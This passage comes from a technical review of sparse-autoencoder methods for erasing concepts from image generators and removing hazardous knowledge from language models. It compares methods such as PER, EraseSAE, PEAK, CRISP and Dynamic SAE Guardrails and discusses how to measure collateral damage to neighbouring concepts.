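Erasing a horse can damage the image of its rider even if the horse detector is perfect. Each patch in SAeUron's 16 × 16 grid covers about 32 × 32 pixels of a 512-pixel picture, so a patch where the rider's leg crosses the horse's flank represents both. Zeroing a specific horse feature could leave the leg's features in place, but PER replaces the patch's entire vector. Padding then extends the damage up the rider's body.

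Cassano and colleagues don't test erasing one of two objects that touch. The UnlearnCanvas prompts name one object and one style, so the retention score doesn't measure whether erasing an object damages another that touches it. Their nudity results are somewhat more relevant, because the target shares patches with an ordinary body. PER reduced SAEmnesia's NudeNet detections from 47 to 27 and the share of images with artefacts from 98% to 39.7%. Cassano and colleagues don't report whether the people in those images otherwise stayed the same.

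PER did little to reduce artefacts when the target was dogs or humans. With SAeUron, the artefact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the SAE's detection.

### Confining the erasure in a video

Wang and colleagues' EraseSAE also uses features as detectors, but fills the detected regions with what the model would generate for a harmless prompt. Its SAE has one part for the general scene and another for the targets, with a separate block of features for each target. During training, cross-attention maps show where the target is. The loss trains the scene part to reconstruct the background, and penalises a target's features for firing outside the target's region or on another concept.

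To choose features, EraseSAE uses a version of the worst-neighbour score suggested earlier. Leaving out a small constant and a filter for unreliable features, the score is

$$\mu_i(C)\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\mu_i(C)}{\max_R \mu_i(R)}\right)$$

where $R$ covers the background and the other labelled concepts. With the activations from the earlier example, the identity feature scores 2.8 and "face" 1.1, so the identity feature again ranks first.

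During a chosen range of denoising steps, the method repeats the following:

1. It finds the positions in each frame where the target's features fire and the scene part does not, and turns them into a mask $M$.
2. It predicts the noise once for the user's prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{user}}$) and once for a safe alternative ($\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$).
3. It moves the first prediction towards the second inside the mask only:

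$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{user}} - s\,M\,(\epsilon_{\text{user}} - \epsilon_{\text{safe}})$$

At $s = 1$, the masked region gets exactly the safe prediction, and the rest keeps the original prediction. Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler edits on HunyuanVideo. SSIM measures how closely the edited video matches the unedited one, and 100 means identical.

| Edit | Nudity rate | SSIM |
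|---|---|---|
| Subtract the target's features | 51.30% | 62.31 |
| Zero all activations inside the mask | 6.56% | 53.51 |
| Guide the masked region towards the safe prompt | 7.13% | 65.69 |

Zeroing everything in the mask erases the most but also destroys whatever shares those positions with the target. Guidance erases almost as much and keeps the video closer to the original. It reduced the nudity rate from 28.25% to 2.62% on CogVideoX-5B, a second video model.

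Wang and colleagues also erased each of five celebrities in turn while generating the other four. A face classifier still recognised the erased person in 8.00% of cases on CogVideoX-5B and 19.20% on HunyuanVideo. It recognised the others in 58.60% and 61.50% of cases, respectively. Each of the five had their own block of features in the SAE, so the test doesn't cover celebrities without a label.

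The rider is more likely to remain in the output here than with PER, because the safe prompt can mention him. The model could then redraw him inside the mask, perhaps standing in a field. Wang and colleagues don't test such overlaps. The second prediction also almost doubled generation time on HunyuanVideo, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds per frame.

### Writing the erasure into the weights

All these edits run alongside the model, so anyone with a copy of the model can remove them. PEAK instead uses the SAE to guide fine-tuning and then discards it. Like SNCE, it selects features with 100 pairs of matched prompts. A feature's score is its average activation multiplied by the share of denoising steps at which it ranks among the most active. PEAK keeps features that score high on the nude prompts but not on their counterparts.

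Fine-tuning changes only the cross-attention layers, for 100 steps. With $z_i$ as a feature's activation in the model under training and $z_i^0$ in the original, the loss averages the following over images and positions:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} z_i^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n-|S|}\sum_{i \notin S}(z_i - z_i^0)^2$$

The first term pushes the target's features towards zero, and the second keeps the other features close to their original values. Without the second term, NudeNet found no nudity, but the model lost most of its ability to follow prompts, with the CLIP score on COCO captions falling from 26.63 to 16.64. With $\lambda = 0.02$, detections fell from 582 to 6 and the CLIP score fell only to 26.46.

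The erasure also resisted attacks well. None of 285 adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell collection brought nudity back. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses access to the model to search for prompts, succeeded in 16.10% of cases.

The loss protects individual neighbours less than it appears to. With seven target features and 1,273 others, it penalises a squared change in one other feature about 9,000 times less than the same squared activation in a target feature. Training can therefore alter a few features that a neighbour needs while barely increasing the loss.

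The training prompts also all describe the target, so the second term protects other features only as they appear in the target's pictures. A swimmer in an ordinary beach scene, for example, never appears in training. Training also changes the weights, so it can damage a neighbour even if no feature in $S$ fires for it. *PEAK* reports good retention when the target was Snoopy, with average recognition of other concepts at 94.84%, compared with 94.16% before. This is encouraging, but the average could hide damage to individual neighbours.

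### Choosing an edit

The best approach with a multiplier is to start at 0 and lower it only until the target disappears, checking the pictures as well as the scores. The other choices depend mostly on where the target appears and who controls the model.

| Situation | Suitable edit | Main risk to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| The features are specific and the target is a style | Mild multiplier, with the reconstruction error added back | Shared features that remain in $S$ |
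| The target is a named person and the provider runs the model | Adaptive subtraction in the text encoder | People whose directions overlap with the target's |
| The target is an object that stands apart from others | PER, with as little padding as possible | Anything that touches the object |
| The target overlaps things that should stay, or appears in a video | Masked guidance towards a safe prompt | Anything the safe prompt leaves out |
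| Users will receive the model's weights | Fine-tuning guided by the features, as in PEAK | Damage to concepts that share no features with the target |

PER is a poor fit for styles because a style usually fills the whole picture and leaves no clean patches to copy.

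## Removing knowledge from language models

When the target is a body of knowledge, its neighbours are ordinary questions in the same field. A model that no longer helps with bioweapons should still explain how vaccines work, but both subjects rely on features for viruses, cells and infection. Most experiments use WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They check for side effects with MMLU, a similar test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Both have four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

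### The first attempt

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 for gemma-2b-it.

To choose features, they counted how often each one fired on bioweapons-related papers and on Wikipedia articles, which served as the retain set. They discarded features that fired on more than a small share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and kept the ones that fired most often on the papers. Most Wikipedia articles are about other subjects, so this filter in effect protected history and geography but not biology, since a general feature for viruses or genes can easily pass it.

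Clamping sets a chosen feature to a fixed negative value $-c$ whenever it fires. It affects weak activations differently from scaling, which multiplies the feature by a negative number. If a feature fires at 10 on the target and at 1 on a neighbour, scaling by −2 changes the activations by 30 and 3. Clamping to −20 changes them by 30 and 21, so it affects the neighbour almost as much as the target. Farrell and colleagues nevertheless found that clamping had fewer side effects than scaling, especially with several features, perhaps because scaling makes the strongest activations extreme.

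#### One feature

Their clearest success used feature 9163 in gemma-2b-it, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One WMDP question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The model gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99.

Setting the feature to 0 or −5 changed almost nothing. Between −10 and −15 the model's confidence fell, and at about −20 it assigned C a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not fall until the clamp value went below −30. Farrell and colleagues concluded that zeroing is ineffective and negative values are necessary.

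The edit changed the model's answer in 19 of the 24 orders of the options. But a model that has lost a fact should answer at random, and this one chose a particular wrong answer with high confidence. The edit may have redirected the model to that answer without removing the fact.

#### Many features

Clamping one feature affects only some of the questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it. They compared the results with those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers of the model. RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

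For the same amount of forgetting, the SAE edit hurt performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it interfered less with predicting ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would have to improve before SAE edits could match fine-tuning.

The comparison barely measures the effect on close neighbours. The MMLU questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Only human ageing is close to biology, so a method could have erased most ordinary biology knowledge without losing many points.

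### Editing only when enough features fire

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a gate for the whole text. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, works in four steps:

1. Compute each feature's average squared activation on the hazardous text and on Wikipedia text, and take the ratio. Among the features in the top 5% by this ratio, keep the 10 to 20 with the highest values on the hazardous text.
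2. For a new input, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one of these features fires.
3. Compare that share with a threshold, normally the 95th percentile for Wikipedia passages.
4. If the input exceeds the threshold, clamp all the chosen features on every token. Otherwise, leave it alone.

A single mention of a virus in a history question no longer triggers the edit. The table shows results on gemma-2-2b-it. Each method uses the setting that removed the most target knowledge while the model still answered at least 99% of the selected MMLU questions correctly. The unedited model scores 100% because the test includes only questions it reliably answers correctly. MT-Bench rates written answers from 1 to 10.

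| Method | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100.00% | 100.00% | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.22% | 99.03% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% | 7.78 |

This reverses the 2024 result, judged by the same criteria. The gate seems to be the main reason. MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% with the gate, but clamps beyond −100 lowered it when the gate was removed. The new way of choosing features lowered WMDP accuracy by another 8% on average, even without the gate.

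However, the MMLU subjects were the same four as before, and Muhamed and colleagues included biology only when they erased cybersecurity. In another experiment, they chose 20 features whose descriptions matched the word "Biology", and this version also beat RMU and the 2024 method. Since erasing "Biology" features scored so well, the test cannot show whether harmless biology knowledge survived.

Muhamed and colleagues' experiments on the MUSE benchmark are better evidence about neighbours. In one, the model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it had learned from a fan encyclopedia about them. Its knowledge score fell from 33.90 to 1.79 on the novels and rose from 35.28 to 37.10 on the encyclopedia. In another, the score fell from 29.51 to 0.44 on the BBC articles to be forgotten and only from 26.78 to 25.65 on those to be kept. Subject matter alone could not have separated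 these two sets of articles. However, Muhamed and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the texts in both experiments shortly before, and such recent knowledge may be easier to isolate than knowledge from a model's original training.

### Removing virology and keeping biology

A better retain set contains harmless text from the target's own field. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) chooses features by comparing dangerous biology with safe biology. It warns that this probably inflates its score on biology-related subjects, such as human ageing.

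In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) used a similar contrast and made the suppression permanent. They compared abstracts on expert-level virology (the target text) with abstracts on general biology (the retain text). They first took the features that fired on many more target tokens than retain tokens, then kept those whose total activation was also several times higher on the target text.

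They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights with three losses. One lowers the activation of the chosen features on the target text, another keeps the model's activations on the retain text close to the original, and the third does the same for 20 harmless explanations of topics such as vaccines. As with PEAK in image generators, the edit becomes part of the weights.

The test of neighbouring concepts used school and college biology questions from MMLU. A language model rated the fluency of responses to prompts about the target's field on a scale from 0 to 2.

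| Model and method | WMDP biology | School and college biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |

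RMU lowered Llama's score by only 1.65 points on MMLU as a whole but by 9.06 points on ordinary biology. The earlier experiments could not have detected such a loss. CRISP lowered the biology score by 2.68 points and removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge.

CRISP's advantage was smaller in other tests. When cybersecurity knowledge was removed from Llama, accuracy on computer science questions was 55% with RMU and 53% with CRISP, though CRISP removed more of the cybersecurity knowledge. When the target was Harry Potter, RMU had the better overall score on Llama and CRISP had the better one on Gemma.

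#### Features that CRISP still shares

The features that CRISP chose for hazardous biology include ones for vaccines, yellow fever and the immune response. Doctors and students need knowledge of these topics too, and a multiple-choice test may not reveal everything they lose. One feature in Gemma is labelled "flowers" but also fires on text about viral replication. Another, labelled as a financial-crisis feature, fires on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. A list of short feature descriptions would therefore miss some of the neighbouring concepts that erasure could damage.

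CRISP's fine-tuning lowers the activation of these features only on target text, so the model can learn to keep them active in other contexts. It is less certain how well this works for a harmless question that closely resembles the target text.

#### How strong a baseline is RMU?

The comparisons depend heavily on how well researchers tune RMU. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), RMU lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects adjacent to hazardous biology from 64.88% to 22.99%, about the level of guessing. The paper's own method, which doesn't use an SAE, kept 63.88% on those subjects and reduced WMDP accuracy from 63.55% to 27.26%. The models and settings differ too much to rank this method against CRISP, but its results show that protecting close neighbours doesn't require an SAE.

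Work without SAEs also provides evidence on larger models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method gives lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on Yi-34B-Chat, which is about four times the size of the larger model Ashuach and colleagues used.

The 2024 conclusion no longer holds in general. SAE methods can match or beat RMU on small models, and CRISP does so with real neighbouring concepts. It is still unclear whether SAE methods beat the best fine-tuning methods.

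### Why text is harder than pictures

A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so one bad edit can affect the rest of the answer. If a token-level gate wrongly fired on 1% of tokens, independently, about 87% of harmless 200-token answers would contain at least one edited token. A multiple-choice test would miss most of the consequences because the model answers with only one letter.

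CRISP reduced Llama's fluency score from 1.24 to 0.77, although biology accuracy fell by less than three points. In one example, given the harmless opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the RMU version of Llama continued with disconnected words, while the CRISP version wrote a normal sentence about viral proteins.

The boundary of the target is also less clear. People can usually agree on whether a picture shows Bill Clinton, but it is harder to decide where general virology ends and hazardous virology begins, because a dangerous procedure consists largely of facts that are harmless separately. Suppressing a feature for viral replication would affect both. APP, which adjusts the suppression to the feature's activation, can help only if dangerous use produces different activation values from harmless use.

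#### Narrow targets

A single person's data has a clearer boundary but is difficult for an SAE to isolate. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, studied this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. These authors are split at random into those to forget and those to keep, so the two groups share vocabulary, style and question format. Erasing with features from ordinary SAEs damaged knowledge of both groups almost equally.

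Zehavi and colleagues trace this to the reconstruction loss. If $E_j$ is the average squared length that concept $j$ contributes to the activations, and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures, the loss is, under simplifying assumptions,

$$\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reduces its loss most by representing concepts that contribute a lot to it. An author's identity can be important for an answer and still contribute almost nothing to the loss. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the target's activations after removing the background.

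Their solution resembles SAEParate. They rewrite each author's questions in several ways, then train one block of features to respond similarly to all the versions and differently to retained text. A separate block represents what the texts have in common, and only the author-specific block can be edited. They report that the method greatly improves on standard SAEs but is only competitive with RMU and another fine-tuning method.

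#### A detector that replaces the answer

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, leave the SAE features unedited and train a linear classifier on how often and how strongly they fire during an answer. When the classifier detects the target, the model replies "I don't know."

On a small DeepSeek model, the method reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 32.81% to 0%, while MMLU fell only from 36.04% to 35.54%. The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the unedited model was already close to guessing, and "I don't know" always counts as wrong, so a model that knew nothing would score higher by guessing.

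On TOFU, with a small Gemma model, the score on authors the model was meant to remember fell from 36.64% to 34.85%. A harmless question that triggers the detector loses its whole answer, so the harm to neighbouring concepts depends entirely on the false-alarm rate. In the cybersecurity experiment, Li and colleagues traced several false alarms to a feature for openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the target data. Harmless answers can share this feature because of their style, so a retain set with the right topics would not necessarily expose the problem.

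### Damage that sharing does not explain

An edit can also harm concepts that use none of the chosen features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They found a feature linked to refusal and clamped it to a high positive value.

| Value of the refusal feature | Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
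|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.33% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 10 | 90.65% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| 12 | 96.02% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

The model scored lower because it made more mistakes, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, and on MMLU the model chose option C far more often than the other options. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, performance could fall even further. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its MMLU score, from 67.95% to 59.09%.

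The arithmetic of clamping makes such damage plausible. If the edit sets feature $i$ to a value $v$ and restores the reconstruction error, then

$$x' = x + (v-z_i)f_i$$

When the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is 0, but the edit still adds $v f_i$. It therefore changes the model's activations even on a maths question unrelated to refusal or philosophy. Multiplying $z_i$ by a constant would leave those activations unchanged.

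O'Brien and colleagues amplified features, whereas erasure suppresses them, so erasure may not cause the same amount of damage. Like amplification, though, clamping a feature to a large negative value adds a long vector to the activations. Farrell and colleagues add this vector only where the feature fires, while Dynamic SAE Guardrails adds it to every token once the gate opens. If a harmless question opens the gate by mistake, the model's answer could be much worse.

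Discarding the reconstruction error also damages the model. When Farrell and colleagues replaced gemma-2-2b-it's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without changing any features, the prediction loss rose by 0.886, raising perplexity about 2.4-fold. Zehavi and colleagues also found that this step harmed knowledge they meant to keep, before they removed anything.

### A control with random features

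The cause matters because the remedies differ. If neighbours suffer because they share features with the target, a better choice of features should help. If they suffer because the edit is too large, even perfectly specific features won't protect them once the edit reaches their activations. One can separate the two causes with random features of equal strength:

1. Run the real edit on the neighbours' prompts and record which tokens change, and by how much.
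2. Pick the same number of random features that fire about as often in ordinary text but do not fire on these prompts.
3. Change the same tokens along the random features' directions, scaled so that each vector moves by the same distance as before.
4. Repeat this with several random sets and compare the neighbours' scores with those under the real edit.

The control should use features from the dictionary, because pushes along arbitrary directions did no harm in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests. Running the reconstruction with no edit also helps, because it shows how much damage comes from the SAE's error.

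| Result on the neighbours | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the real edit does harm | Shared features, or unusual sensitivity to these directions | The choice of features |
| Both edits do similar harm | The size of the edit | The strength, or a gate |
| The unedited reconstruction does harm | Reconstruction error | Add the error back |

In a related control on the target, Farrell and colleagues used the original features to decide when to intervene but pushed along the directions of random ones. In gemma-2-2b-it, this erased much less and added more loss on ordinary web text, so the particular directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions erased just as well, so the SAE may have worked mainly as a detector, with the edit disrupting whatever the model was about to answer.

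The two experiments used different SAEs, layers and ways of choosing features, which makes it hard to tell why they disagree. Both also measured damage on web text rather than on biology questions, where shared features would matter most. For CRISP, the equivalent control is to fine-tune with the same three losses against a random set of features. If the model retained ordinary biology knowledge equally well, the explanation would be the retain text and the losses that protect that knowledge, not the choice of SAE features.

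## Testing whether the neighbours survived

A control with random features can explain why neighbouring concepts were damaged, but only after measuring which ones were damaged and how badly. Published scores are a poor guide to this because most average over many neighbours, some of which were also used to choose the features.

### The order of work

1. List the target's neighbours from closest to most distant, before looking at any features.
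2. Put some of them in the retain set and keep the rest for testing.
3. Generate images of every neighbour with the unedited model.
4. Insert the SAE with every multiplier at 1 and generate the images again.
5. Switch on the erasure and generate them a third time, with the same prompts and random seeds.

The list of neighbours comes first because anyone who has already seen the features may be tempted to pick neighbours that erasing them won't affect. Amara and colleagues' four relations, from similar appearance to habitual pairs, are a good source of entries. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of closeness for ranking them. One is the similarity between the two concepts' CLIP text embeddings. The other is the number of changes in size, colour or material that separate the concepts, so "red car" is one change away from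 "blue car".

Whoever writes the list also has to decide which concepts belong to the target. If the target is "vehicle", a red car is part of it and a traffic light is a neighbour. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" with six methods that don't use SAEs, prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars, still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time.

A simple way to split the list is to assign every second neighbour to the retain set and the rest to the test group, so that both contain close and distant neighbours. The test group must also be left out of the SAE's labels and not be used to tune the multiplier. Tian and colleagues' celebrity experiment had no such group.

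The baseline is the unedited model's score. If that model can draw a neighbour only 60% of the time, a score of 55% after the erasure is a small loss. Kim and colleagues' dog-breed test did not include this baseline.

Step 4 measures how much the SAE itself degrades the images. If the method adds the reconstruction error back, the images should match the unedited model's almost exactly, and any visible difference points to a bug. If the method discards the error, the images may be worse even before the erasure. Suppose a neighbour is recognisable in 92% of the unedited model's images, 88% with the SAE inserted and 70% after the erasure. The SAE then accounts for 4 points of the drop and the edit for 18. If the method uses a gate, recording how often it opens for each neighbour is also useful.

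Neighbours need testing both alone and beside the target. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird" and erased the bench. In one case, the model drew a wooden bird, which a test that only checks for a bird would count as a success. The second object took on the target's attribute in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure, depending on the method.

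### What an average hides

UnlearnCanvas has 20 objects, so erasing one leaves 19 to retain. If the erasure destroys one of them completely and leaves the other 18 perfect, retention accuracy is

$$\frac{18}{19} = 94.7\%$$

A reader who sees only this average can't tell whether every object became slightly worse or one disappeared.

The obvious remedy is to report the worst neighbour's score alongside the average, but with few images the worst score is partly bad luck. If all 19 objects have a true retention of 95% and each is tested on 20 images, there is a 77% chance that at least one scores 85% or lower. With 100 images each, the chance is below 1%. If generating that many is impractical, one can retest only the lowest few neighbours, using fresh seeds, and report the second result.

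Plotting each neighbour's loss against its closeness to the target also helps. Saha and colleagues did this for their six methods and found that the closest concepts lost the most. The average score CLIP gave to concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Their benchmark contains 79 kinds of everyday object but no people, so it can't show what happens to concepts close to an erased celebrity.

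The shape of such a plot is a clue to the cause. If the loss is about the same at every distance, the edit is probably too strong, or the SAE reconstructs badly. If the loss is larger for closer neighbours, that suggests shared features. If one neighbour is harmed and the rest are not, that suggests a feature that only this neighbour shares with the target, as happened with cats and dogs in SAeUron. The plot should show each neighbour as its own point, because averaging over distance bands would hide this last case.

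### Comparing methods at equal erasure

Any method with a multiplier can trade retention of neighbouring concepts for stronger erasure, as Kim and colleagues showed by testing different strengths. If one paper reported results at a mild setting and another at a strong one, readers might mistake the same SAE for two methods with different merits.

To compare methods fairly, evaluators should run each one at several strengths and compare how well it retains neighbouring concepts at the same erasure accuracy, such as 95%. They should also report when a method never reaches that accuracy. Erasure must also hold under prompts written to recover the target.

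The comparison can instead cap the side effects and measure how much of the concept is erased. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for language-model SAEs, does this for hazardous biology. It tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discards those that bring accuracy on selected MMLU questions below 99%, and reports the lowest WMDP score among the rest. This rule is sensible, but to protect neighbours, the limit would have to apply to ordinary biology instead of Farrell and colleagues' four MMLU subjects.

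Choosing the best of many settings also inflates the result if the same prompts are used for both tuning and reporting. Suppose 16 settings all have a true erasure accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on its own 100 images. The best of them will score about 87% on average, by chance. Many image papers tune the multiplier for each concept, so this can happen again for every target. Tuning on one set of prompts and neighbours and reporting on another avoids the problem.

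### Checking an SAE with probes

Generating hundreds of images per neighbour is slow. Checking with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations, is much faster. If switching off the features for cats makes the probe for dogs much less accurate, the two concepts probably share features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests for language models based on this idea.

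#### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs texts from several related classes, such as short biographies of architects, dentists and lawyers. It works as follows:

1. Train one probe per class to tell that class from the others.
2. For each class, score every feature by how much it contributes to the class's probe, and select the top $N$.
3. Switch off the features selected for one class and measure the accuracy of every probe.
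4. Repeat this for each class.

The score in step 2 for feature $a$ and class $c$ is

$$(f_a \cdot w_c)\,\big(\mu_a(c) - \mu_a(\neg c)\big)$$

where $w_c$ is the probe's weight vector and $\mu_a$ is the feature's average activation, with and without the class. The first factor measures how far the feature's direction pushes the probe. The second removes features that fire equally for everything.

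Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of class $j$'s probe before the edit, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy with class $i$'s features switched off. The TPP score is the average drop for the intended probes minus the average drop for the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The formula printed in the 2024 paper uses maxima, and the one in *SAEBench* uses averages. Both subtract $A_j$ from $A_{i,j}$, which would make a good score negative. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the score in terms of drops, as in the formula above.

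The table shows a hypothetical example with four classes. Each number is the drop in a probe's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Features switched off | Cat probe | Dog probe | Horse probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | 28 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Horse | 3 | 3 | 38 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The intended drops average 40 points and the other 12 average 5.7, so TPP is 34.3 points. This looks good even though erasing cats does three-quarters as much damage to dogs as to cats. TPP has the same weakness as retention accuracy. A better measure of an erasure is the intended drop in the target's own row minus the largest unintended drop in that row, which is only 10 points for cats.

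#### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests two concepts that usually appear together, so it is relevant to pairs such as horses and riders. Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses only. The probe could use either gender or profession to distinguish the two groups, so it relied on a mixture of both. They then switched off the gender features and tested the probe on a balanced set of men and women in both professions.

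If the SAE represents gender separately, the probe should now identify professions better. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the best SAE raised accuracy on profession from 72% to 91%, while accuracy on gender fell from 77% to 52%, close to chance. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ were 95%, the score would be $19/23 \approx 0.83$. An SAE that mixed gender and profession in the same features would damage both and score much lower.

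#### Findings and later use

In the 2024 experiments, TopK SAEs beat the older ReLU design on both tests. *SAEBench* ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs and added the reconstruction error back after each edit, so that only the chosen features changed. Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual numbers of active features. For most other designs, SCR got worse as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to splitting or absorption. This is another reason not to assume that a larger SAE will protect neighbours better.

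Later papers have mostly used the tests to evaluate SAEs in general. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses TPP to evaluate a new activation rule, *Aligned Training* (2026) compares training methods with SCR, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses both. For image encoders, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) introduces a related test that changes one attribute of a picture and checks whether the matching features respond. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on that test too.

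But the scores are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs, despite having worked on *SAEBench*. With 50 features switched off, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an average TPP of 0.094, but the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. TPP with 50 or more features also fell during training in every SAE that Chanin tested, as if training made them worse.

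Chanin also used *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial activations whose true features are known. At ten features, TPP scores had practically no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. A perfect SAE, built from those directions, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

These results are strong evidence against using TPP and SCR to choose between SAEs. They matter less to someone who already has an SAE and wants to know whether erasing the concept of cats also damages the concept of dogs, because a single row of the matrix shows that more directly than an average over all classes. Both scores fell to about zero when Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder directions, so the tests do respond to what the edit removes. It still makes sense to repeat the measurement with several seeds and treat a large drop in the neighbour's probe accuracy as a warning.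 Stable probe accuracy doesn't prove that the neighbour is safe, since the generator may respond to the edited vector differently from a linear classifier.

### Weaknesses of automatic judges

Even with the right images, a poor judge can give the wrong result. The UnlearnCanvas classifier assigns every picture to one of 20 objects. A badly drawn dog may still look more like a dog than like any of the other 19, so the concept counts as retained. The classifier was also trained on the benchmark's own images, which makes it less reliable on pictures from other generators. A vision-language model is more flexible, but the one that Cassano and colleagues used was far more lenient than human judges.

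The CLIP score is a poor test of identity. A portrait of the wrong man in a suit still matches most of the prompt "a portrait of Bill Clinton in a suit", so the score may fall only slightly when the face changes. For people, a face classifier or Shivam and colleagues' comparison with the face the unedited model generates is much more informative.

Some papers also use CLIP to recognise objects. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses the version whose text encoder is also used by Stable Diffusion v1.4. If that encoder represents two neighbours too similarly, Stable Diffusion and CLIP may both confuse them. Saha and colleagues reduce this risk by adding three models that answer questions about the image, and all four models gave similar results.

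#### What NudeNet counts

NudeNet's totals depend on which body parts a paper counts. *Beyond Text Prompts* includes feet, armpits and bellies, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only the anus, genitalia and female breasts. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), armpits make up 485 of the unedited model's 1,042 detections.

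The choice of which body parts to count can reverse a ranking. *RealEra* (2024) reports 93 detections for its own method and 111 for MACE. If only genitalia and female breasts count, RealEra leaves 29 and MACE leaves 25. RealEra looks clearly better on the totals, but the difference in the narrower count is too small to prefer either method.

The broad count is misleading for neighbours. A picture of someone barefoot on a beach is a harmless neighbour of nudity, but an erasure gets a better score if it removes the bare feet. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a low detection rate doesn't show that the requested scene is still there.

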